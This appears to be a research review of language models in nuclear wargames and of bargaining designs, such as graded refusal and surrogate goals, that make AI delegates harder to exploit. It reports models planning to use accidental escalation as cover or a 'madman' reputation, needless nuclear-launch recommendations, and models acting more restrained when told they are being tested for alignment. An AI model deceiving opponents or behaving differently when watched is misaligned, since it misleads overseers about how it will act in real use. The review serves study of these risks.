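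Whether assuming intent was an error depends on the opponent. If an opponent deliberately exceeds its signal 60% of the time, and 10% of its remaining actions exceed it by accident, then accidents account for 4 of every 64 escalations beyond the signal, and assuming intent is right about 94% of the time. If the opponent deliberately exceeds its signal only 10% of the time, with the same accident rate for its remaining actions, accidents account for 9 of every 19, and assuming intent is wrong nearly half the time. The assumption would do more harm against a generally honest opponent, whose accidents look like a sudden change of character.

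Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because an opponent that had escalated on purpose could make the same excuse. A rival could exploit a delegate that always believed the excuse by escalating, apologizing and keeping what it had gained. An admission would need some support to be useful, such as an immediate return to a lower rung.

Several models reasoned that staying silent could help them. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had opened a "'madman' window", because its rival might now expect unpredictable escalation. Claude reasoned that an accident could "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear deployment by making it look like part of a plan. In another game Claude raised the opposite concern, that the accident had exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. An accident gave these models some reputation for recklessness without their having chosen the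 risk. The quotations show only what the models planned, and Payne does not report whether any rival backed down as a result.

How Payne designed and counted accidents also affects the other results. Accidents could only make an action more escalatory. They produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars, both in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The LessWrong critique notes that both games ended at once, so neither side could respond to the mistake. It also objects that Payne combines accidents and choices in the totals, and calls GPT-5.2 "willing" to reach all-out war even though it never chose to.

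The same problem affects one of the paper's main examples, the game in which each government was fighting for survival. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for actions that didn't match its words, and lists its last move as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000. But GPT-5.2 had announced several tactical strikes and chosen the same option, and the accident then raised the action to 1,000. If the other figures on signals also include accidents, they overstate how often models meant to go further than they announced.

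The third all-out war was Gemini's own decision, made on turn 4 of the scenario whose instructions warned each leader that an enemy attack was imminent and that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

### What training might explain

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. If raters favor diplomatic answers over aggressive ones, a model may learn to avoid escalation even when it needs to escalate to win. On this account, training makes the model very reluctant to escalate but doesn't rule it out, and the model can still escalate when it expects certain defeat.

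Payne reports that GPT-5.2 kept some limits even in its most aggressive games. It never chose all-out war. When it ordered several tactical strikes, it described them as "strictly limited to military targets" and as avoiding population centres. Gemini, in contrast, threatened a full nuclear launch against its opponent's cities.

These are observations of what GPT-5.2 did and wrote, but the link to training is a conjecture, and Payne says it is impossible to prove from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie find the general idea reasonable but also treat it as a hypothesis. They describe this kind of training as popular among leading developers, so its use alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 held back when Claude and Gemini did not. The cause would have to be how OpenAI applied it or some other difference between the models.

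GPT-5.2 may also have been responding to the payoffs. Restraint seems to carry little risk when many turns are left and a lot on the last one, so a model with no special aversion to escalation might still wait. This wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 kept waiting in open-ended games that it was steadily losing, but its habit of expecting milder moves from its rivals might.

A simpler experiment suggests that GPT-5.2 has no general reluctance to choose the top rung. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest against a state that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 English-language runs. In 30 of those, its side already held 55% of the disputed resource against the opponent's 10% and would have won without launching. Its launch rate was at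 least 93% in Japanese, French and Portuguese.

The setting differed from Payne's in ways that encouraged a launch. The prompt presented the contest as an academic game and the leadership as expecting to win, and it did not mention civilians. The model also faced no risk of retaliation. But a trained aversion to nuclear war should have shown up at least sometimes when the launch was unnecessary. GPT-5.2's restraint in the tournament may therefore have depended heavily on the risk of retaliation, or on having more turns to play.

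Touchent also found that a later Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, made different launch recommendations depending on the language. When its side was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. A separate test kept the same English prompt and changed only the instruction about which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93% with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. An opponent who had learned how Claude behaves in one language could misjudge it in another.

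A developer could test Payne's conjecture more directly by running the same model before and after training on human feedback, in the same scenario, with and without a deadline. If the earlier version escalated freely in open-ended games and the later one did not, that would support the conjecture that feedback taught GPT-5.2 its restraint.

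## Other crisis simulations and the causes of escalation

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough version of that comparison. It tested the ordinary GPT-4 alongside a base version that had no training on human feedback. In a scenario that began without a conflict, 7.1% of the base version's actions were nuclear, while the ordinary version took no nuclear actions. The base version once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The difference in nuclear actions fits the idea that feedback makes models more restrained. However, the base version was also worse at following instructions, and its prompts left out the record of past actions.

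Training is only one possible cause of escalation. A model may also escalate because the researchers gave it a goal that was hard to reach without escalating, or few peaceful moves to choose from.

### The first wargames

In each run of Rivera and colleagues' wargame, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, which ranged from disarmament to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. The nations also kept building up their militaries.

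Nuclear actions were rare among the four models trained on feedback. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate in the peaceful scenario, at 0.2% of its actions. But a simulation involved more than 500 actions, so GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation.

Rivera and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that models might learn to escalate from writing on international relations, which is more about how nations enter conflicts than how they leave them. They acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied agents without conflicting goals. Even in the scenario without a conflict, some nations were described as wanting to change the world order.

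Later researchers used newer models and had different models face each other, as Payne did. They also began to vary parts of the exercise to see which affected the result.

### A wargame with and without a set goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, through a military crisis over a disputed border, writing their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

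In the first game, both sides set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which gave it a slight advantage. The two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the final game, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear use.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. Panda and Reddie, whose essay they answer, instead blame training text that is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike in Payne's game, the players in theirs began without set goals and wrote their own moves. Either difference could explain why they saw so little escalation at first.

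To separate the two, they propose using one version of a model and one scenario to test all four combinations of set or self-chosen goals with listed or freely written moves. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs per combination, a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 40% would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be chance. More runs of the same model would not show whether other models behave the same way.

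If assigned goals do cause escalation, principals would still have reason to worry, because a delegate in a negotiation normally has a goal, often to resolve the dispute on the principal's terms. A model that finds compromises when it chooses its own aims may behave quite differently when a principal tells it what to win.

### A benchmark on nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on what a state should do in 151 invented situations. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Half the situations were crises, in which the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The others concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear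 programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

In the crises, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, since no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. A model's choices in crises were a poor predictor of its other choices. For example, Claude was among the least forceful in crises but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

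Models also often answered the same crisis prompt differently when asked again.

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

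A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose "no escalation" most often, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Inconsistency could help an opponent who can try again. If a delegate gave way to a given demand in one negotiation out of five, an opponent who could restart without penalty would have a 67% chance of getting at least one concession in five attempts.

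Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their fixed list of answers left out ones the models would have preferred. They repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 arms-control alternatives proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives resembled the model's usual answer. Of the 12 that did not, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. A fixed list can therefore hide a willingness to make conditional deals, which matters in bargaining. But this small check does not suggest that the list caused most of the escalation.

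Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison.

### How wording changes the answer

The models' choices depended heavily on the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy. For example, a quarter of the answers for China in the "None of the above" check mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reported on an earlier benchmark in which all eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France, and less for China. That benchmark used older models and asked about foreign policy more broadly,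 so the effect of a country in one set of questions may not carry over to another.

Added pressure had a smaller effect. In some crisis prompts, Jensen and colleagues included a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

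In Payne's tournament, the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions, so GPT-5.2's reversal in those games could have come from the deadlines or the wording. In the benchmark, similar sentences raised GPT-5.2's rate by only about four points, which makes wording alone a slightly less likely explanation. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.2 faced no live opponent in the benchmark and could not lose anything.

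Telling models that they are being tested can have a larger effect. In Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Adding this sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

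The sentence also changed which factor affected the models most. That factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 of them with it. This was mainly because success and domestic support mattered less, rather than because the models consistently gave civilian casualties more weight.

A principal who tells a delegate that it is being tested may therefore see more restraint during the test than the delegate will show in real use. An opponent could also try to make a delegate more cautious by claiming that the negotiation is an alignment test. Chupilkin did not study this, and a delegate might ignore such a claim from an adversary.

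How a question is asked can determine whether a model answers. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The experiment therefore presented the launch as one of several moves in a fictional contest.

These results suggest that escalation depends on both the model and the exercise. Jensen and colleagues gave all eight models the same questions and options, yet one chose nuclear options almost three times as often as another. But the same model can give very different answers when researchers change its country, its language or a single sentence. League and Dawson's results suggest that a goal may have a similar effect.

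### What simulations can show

A single clear example in a simulation can expose a dangerous tendency, but showing that a model is safe enough for consequential use is much harder, because a model that behaves well in one set of scenarios may fail in another. Rivera and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to evaluate how such agents would react in complex, real situations. Scale AI still says that even a well-designed evaluation would not by itself show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions. Chupilkin's result suggests that a model may also behave better because it knows it is being evaluated.

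In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the value of crisis simulations lies in mapping possible paths to escalation rather than predicting which one will happen. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of future conflicts, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, before their survival was in danger. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and few conflicts ended in a decisive victory.

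Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and takes this as support for the simulations. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Keay drew on human exercises when designing the scenarios and gave the model lessons from wargames to read. The model also had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, which may have made it more cautious.

Other simulations use models to play an enemy against people. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise about an Arctic conflict between NATO and Russia. The exercise tested whether an AI adversary could pursue consistent aims over several turns, respect limits on escalation and behave in ways that experts found realistic.

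Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model can replace a human player. Cohen argues that the grudges, preferences and faulty memories people bring to a game help it resemble a real conflict. This objection matters less when the aim is to study a model that a government may use, and Cohen makes an exception for governments that expect to let models make strategic decisions. League and Dawson think that knowing which models an adversary uses, and for which problems, could help a state predict the adversary's decisions. The same knowledge would help the state tailor a threat to the model making those decisions.

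### Testing whether a model gives way

A tendency to escalate is different from a tendency to give way under pressure. A model might start few wars because it favors peaceful outcomes but still never give in to a threat, or it might attack weak rivals but give way to any opponent that seems reckless.

*Age of LLM* (2026) comes closer to testing the second tendency. In this strategy game, two models compete with incomplete information and can issue ultimatums. A player who accepts one gets 0.5 points and the proposer gets 3, the same as for a win. A draw is worth 1 point, and defeat and mutual destruction are worth 0. If a draw is impossible, a player should accept an ultimatum when its chance of winning is below one in six. But unlike in Chicken, a player that expects to lose has no extra reason to fear mutual destruction. The instructions also present nuclear and military victory as the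 main aims and peace only as a way to force a draw.

| Study | Opponent | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Copies of the same model | Escalation |
| League and Dawson | Another AI player | Escalation with and without a set goal |
| Jensen and colleagues | Described in the question, with no further moves | Choice of response |
| Chupilkin | None | Willingness to start a war |
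| Touchent | Nine scripted rounds against a state without nuclear weapons | Willingness to launch |
| *Age of LLM* | Another model that can issue ultimatums | Competitive play, which can include yielding |

A direct test of exploitation would need an opponent whose behaviour the researchers control, and they could adapt Touchent's method for this. In that study, every model saw the same nine rounds and decided only the tenth, so the earlier moves could not explain differences between languages. A test of yielding could keep the language fixed and vary the opponent's behaviour, but the opponent would also need to be able to hurt the delegate.

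Such a test would have a correct answer if it used the earlier payoffs for Chicken. Suppose the researchers tell the delegate that 5% of opponents will stand firm, and that these opponents make wild threats just as often as those who will swerve. Since 5% is below the 10% threshold, the delegate should stand firm whether or not it receives a wild threat. If it yields more often after one, opponents can exploit it with threats that carry no information. Raising the share who stand firm to 20% would test whether the delegate also yields when it should.

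Testing precommitment requires another comparison, because yielding can be the delegate's best choice once an opponent has made a binding commitment. One group of opponents would see how the delegate had responded to earlier commitments before deciding whether to bind themselves. A second group would face the same stakes and options but decide without seeing those responses. If the first group bound themselves more often and left the principal worse off, the delegate's policy would have encouraged the commitments.

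Researchers would also need to vary whether the opponent stops making demands after a concession. The story should not follow a famous crisis too closely. In some Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A delegate in a copy of the Cuban missile crisis might likewise repeat what Kennedy did instead of responding to its opponent.

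## Designs that make an agent harder to exploit

A principal chooses its delegate's policy before the contest, so it can look for one that leaves opponents less to gain from threats. The delegate might refuse every threat, or refuse just often enough to make threats unprofitable. It might also steer threats towards something harmless.

### Never giving in

Suppose an opponent in Chicken knows that the delegate will stand firm whatever happens. With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent gets −10 if it throws out its steering wheel and −1 if it yields, so it yields. Bluffing doesn't help, because the delegate ignores the bluff and the opponent still has to yield. In both cases the principal gets +1.

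The policy fails against opponents who stand firm anyway. Some may be reckless, and others may have bound themselves without finding out what the delegate would do. If these opponents make up a share *r* of all opponents, the principal averages 1 − 11*r*. A delegate known to yield to any visible commitment would average −1, because every opponent who knew this would commit. Refusing to yield is therefore better when *r* is below about 18%. The same limit applies to driving on against an opponent who waits to see what the delegate does.

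A refusal policy also needs a definition of a threat. Two delegates that never yield in Chicken crash every time they meet, and each can regard the other as the aggressor. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* bases the distinction on why the other side won't move. An agent may swerve to avoid a boulder, but not to avoid a driver who committed to going straight because other drivers would swerve. By the same reasoning, a tenant can pay rent to avoid eviction without rewarding a threat, since the landlord would evict a non-payer to let the home to someone else, even if the prospect of eviction didn't make tenants pay.

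This rule would spare a delegate some pointless crashes without rewarding precommitment. But the delegate has to know why its opponent is immovable, and an opponent that made itself immovable for gain will hide the reason. For example, it might send a go-between who cannot change the offer. A delegate that treated the go-between as a natural obstacle would be giving in to the opponent.

### Graded refusal

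In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a less rigid rule, under which an agent may accept an unfair bargain only if the opponent also gets less than it would have from a fair one.

Yudkowsky's example is four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give it 14 and the other 9. Accepting would be better than getting 8, but an agent that accepts will get the same offer from everyone who reads its code, so the rule is to reject it. If the opponent sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for the agent is fair, the agent rejects that split too, but the rule allows a bargain that gives the opponent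 11 and the agent 10. The opponent would have got 12 from an even split, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what it thinks is fair.

Often a delegate can only accept or refuse, but it can still make an unfair demand unprofitable by refusing it at random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an agent that has committed to a probability of accepting each possible split of $10. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, 50 each is fair, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. If an opponent demands 70 and the delegate accepts with probability *p*, the opponent gets 70*p* on average, which is less than 50 as long as *p* is below 5/7. The delegate therefore accepts just under 71.4% of the time.

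The table shows what the principal gets on average under three policies, when the opponent can demand either 50 or 70.

| Opponent | Always accept | Never accept less than 50 | Accept a demand for 70 just under 5/7 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the policy and cannot change its demand later | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Bluffs, and will settle for 50 if refused | 30 | 50 | 36 |
| Demands 70 whatever the delegate's policy | 30 | 0 | 21 |

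Graded refusal is a form of brinkmanship. When the opponent insists on 70, the delegate deliberately creates a chance of about 29% that both sides get nothing, even though accepting would give its principal 30 for certain and the gamble gives an average of 21. This deters the opponent only if it believes the delegate will take the risk, much as Schelling's opponent had to believe in the roulette wheel, and the deterrent is lost if the principal steps in to accept the 30.

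The defence is weak against bluffers because they lose little when refused. An opponent that can fall back on 50 averages 64 by demanding 70 first, so it does better by bluffing. To deter bluffing, the delegate has to make its refusal final or offer worse terms afterwards. Yudkowsky points out that an opponent may also be able to go elsewhere and get the same offer again. If a firm runs many copies of a delegate and opponents can move freely between them, an opponent demanding 70 gets it after 1.4 attempts on average.

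The required chance of breakdown is smaller if a breakdown does more harm. If each side loses 1,000 units in a breakdown instead of ending up with nothing, the delegate has to refuse a demand for 70 only about 1.9% of the time. Against an immovable opponent, who demands 70 regardless, its principal averages about 11. If all other opponents respond to the policy by asking for 50, graded refusal beats always accepting as long as fewer than about half of opponents are immovable. Flat refusal beats always accepting only if fewer than 1.9% are.

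That calculation assumes that the opponent fears the disaster as much as the delegate thinks it does. If the opponent would lose nothing from the disaster, it still gets almost 69 on average when the chance of refusal is 1.9%. An opponent could therefore exploit a graded policy by pretending to have more to lose. Graded refusal also cannot deter a truly reckless opponent, though it limits the damage far better than flat refusal does.

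How often a delegate has to refuse unfair terms also depends on other principals' delegates. A comment under Yudkowsky's post points out that a few agents who accept unfair terms can make it worthwhile for everyone to demand them. If 10% of delegates always accept a demand for 70 and opponents can't tell which ones they are, the rest have to refuse about 32% of the time to make the demand unprofitable. That rises to about 41% if 30% always accept.

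### When both sides think they are being fair

Graded refusal can cause breakdowns between two honest agents. Suppose each believes it deserves 60 of the 100 units. If one asks for 60, the other thinks 40 would have been fair and refuses just over a third of the time. The first then averages about 40 units and the second about 27. With flat refusal they would never agree. If each believed it deserved 70, graded refusal would end in breakdown 57% of the time.

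*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents may make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs or reason differently when computation is limited.

Agents can avoid the gamble if they have intermediate bargains to choose from. Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both sides at every step. For example, a list might start with 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is extreme, the two lists should meet at some outcome. The agents lose part of what they could have shared, but they know how much, which is much safer than gambling if the alternative to agreement is war.

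In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side receive the share that the other side considers fair for it. In the prisoner's dilemma example, this gives the agent 11 and its opponent 12, which is better for both than the 10 and 11 that Yudkowsky's rule allows. But an agent's idea of fairness then no longer affects its own payoff, so it can lower the other side's share without lowering its own, out of spite or as a new threat. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's rule, arguing that even a tiny penalty gives such an agent a reason to be fair. A smaller penalty wastes less when two honest agents disagree, so the best size depends on how much bad faith a delegate expects.

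*Cooperative Oracles* makes the approach more formal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not treat as exploitation. The paper doesn't specify which outcomes belong in the set. Yudkowsky likewise takes a "magical" definition of fairness as given.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, which the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, are meant to make a delegate's refusals less harmful, though it will still sometimes give in to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.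 If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose Bob's agent gives in to 60% of such threats and Alice always carries them out when it refuses. Bob still leaves the market 60% of the time, but the advertisements no longer hurt him the other 40%. The surrogate goal therefore doesn't protect him from a bluffer, who never meant to carry out the threat. If Alice has irrevocably committed to burning money, he avoids the harm that would have followed a refusal. If she is reckless and wants to hurt him anyway, she has no reason to switch to burning money.

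If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice may also stay with the original one. Bob could give Alice a reason to switch by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this has the drawback of also changing how the agent treats someone who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence.

Alice might also threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns against a surrogate goal that overlaps with the original. For example, if a person who fears death adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat targets both goals. Even if the goals are unrelated, a threatener may target both to make the threat as large as possible. The paper suggests that a surrogate goal with no upper limit might be safer than a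 yes-or-no one, presumably because the threatener could then enlarge the harmless threat instead of adding a harmful one.

### A disaster that both sides share

Alice chooses how to hurt Bob and can substitute a harmless act, so Bob can deflect her threat on his own. In Chicken, however, both drivers cause the harmful collision. If only one driver's delegate treats a pretend collision as a real one, the other side can still drive a real car at it. Both sides have to change their delegates' instructions to replace the collision with something harmless.

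*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change that leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played the original game. In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it.

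| | Bobbesia demands the desert | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands the desert** | −3, −3 with armies; 1, 1 without | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country would normally raise an army, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3.

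In the symmetric equilibrium, each side makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war occurs in one case out of 16 and each country gets an average payoff of 0.75. Under the new instructions there is no war and each averages 1. To see that the change helps both, the countries only need to believe that their representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way. They don't need to know these probabilities or agree on who would have won.

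Each country has to make its new instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, Bobbesia could wait for Aliceland to disarm and then invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under fairly mild assumptions, once both countries have given such conditional instructions, neither gains by changing its own while the other's stay the same.

One side can sometimes make a safe improvement alone. In another of their examples, two owners each deploy a robot. The first robot guards a shared resource because the second would steal from it, and the guarding slows both robots down. The second robot's owner can order it not to steal, without changing the robots' conflict over which project to work on. The first robot then doesn't need to guard the resource, and both owners gain. This works because only one robot was causing the problem, which isn't the case in a collision.

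Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out a difficulty specific to Chicken. People admire the winner for taking a grave risk, so removing the risk may remove part of the prize. A government that stands firm partly to impress its allies might get little credit for winning a contest that everyone knew was harmless.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 write scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or face damaging rumours. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat in which the threatener would burn an equal amount of its own money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse.

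The researchers compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on examples so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- **A three-step method** used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation.
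- **A variant of the three-step method** used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The three-step method keeps the prompts separate because a model may be less likely to give in if its prompt shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the model receives only what looks like an ordinary threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues mainly measured how closely the rate at which a model with the new goal gave in to surrogate threats matched the rate at which the same model gave in to ordinary threats without that goal. They sampled 20 answers per scenario, squared the difference between the two rates for each matching pair of threats, and averaged the squares over the scenarios. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

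They also corrected for chance variation, which matters with so few answers. If a model gave in to each threat half the time, the squared difference between two samples of 20 would still average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 points. The corrected estimate can fall below zero when the true difference is very small.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, with error estimates below zero, but the simple prompt changed them considerably.

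A delegate with this surrogate goal might also protect money from burning when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 other scenarios, including some in which a bush fire threatened a house with cash inside.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 points |
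| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step method | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also lowered some scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 did not. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects. However, the method did poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

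These models are long out of date, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more reliably, though they may also be quicker to identify a surrogate threat as harmless. Limiting the choice to giving in or refusing also made the task easier. A real business might answer an attack campaign with advertisements of its own, and the equivalent response to burning money isn't obvious.

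The preliminary tests revealed a more basic weakness. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to instruct the models to ignore ineffective threats and yield to highly effective ones before they could test anything else. To exploit an unmodified model that gave in to pointless threats, an opponent would not have needed a credible way to hurt anyone.

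The experiment measured only the delegate's behavior. No opponent chose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a surrogate goal would deflect threats in practice. It also didn't test whether an opponent could fool the detection step, for instance by disguising a pointless threat as a surrogate one. The researchers suggest that a later test could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

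### Credibility and the risk of more threats

Alice will switch to burning money only if she believes that Bob's agent minds it. She has reason to doubt this, because Bob himself doesn't mind. Once she has made the surrogate threat, he would gain by overriding the agent and refusing. If she expects him to do that, she will go back to the advertisements. A surrogate goal therefore needs much the same protection from human override as a precommitment.

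In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue that proving a delegate has altered goals seems to require great transparency about how it decides. They study promises that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the players do. In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. They first write their moves on paper, in a "token game", and promise to carry out a particular combination of real actions for each result. The promised actions raise the payoff for a naval clash from −10 to −4 and the loser's payoff from 0 to 2, while the winner still gets 5. The countries can play this game themselves, so neither has to trust the other's delegate.

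The improvement in the seaway game depends on extra outcomes that the countries would not normally reach. Plain Chicken has no such outcomes, and if the drivers only agreed to soften the crash, each would have more reason to stand firm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld later found a way around this that uses an outside bettor. Both drivers would promise to swerve in reality, whatever they wrote on paper, and to make payments that reproduce the original payoffs. With the payoffs used throughout, if both wrote "stand firm", each would pay the bettor 10, the same as its loss in a crash. A bettor who expected this in one meeting out of a hundred would pay up to 0.2 for the contract in advance. At that price, each driver's share of 0.1 exactly cancels its average loss of 0.1 from playing Chicken.

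This could suit firms in a price war because they can pay each other and sign enforceable contracts. It is hard to see what could replace a nuclear war, since a government would have to hand over something it valued as highly as avoiding the war.

A surrogate goal can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose Alice gains $100 if Bob's agent gives in, which it does 60% of the time. If it refuses, running the advertisements she threatened costs her $100, plus $80 in damage to her reputation. Threatening to run them would lose her $12 on average, so she doesn't. But if burning $100 does not hurt her reputation, the surrogate threat to burn it earns her $20 on average.

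Bob could tell the agent to treat the advertisements as equivalent to $180 of burning money, but only Alice knows about the other $80. If he sets the figure too high, threateners will prefer the advertisements, and if he sets it too low, he attracts more threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, in which only the threatener knows what each threat would cost it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists the problem first among the obstacles.

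### Would both sides agree?

A safe Pareto improvement makes both sides better off if both adopt it, but each may still worry about what the other will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, discusses this in an April 2026 research agenda. Its main concern is that a side may demand more if it expects conflict to be harmless. For example, if Aliceland knows that a clash with Bobbesia will not lead to war, it might send a more aggressive representative, which would give Bobbesia reason to reject the scheme.

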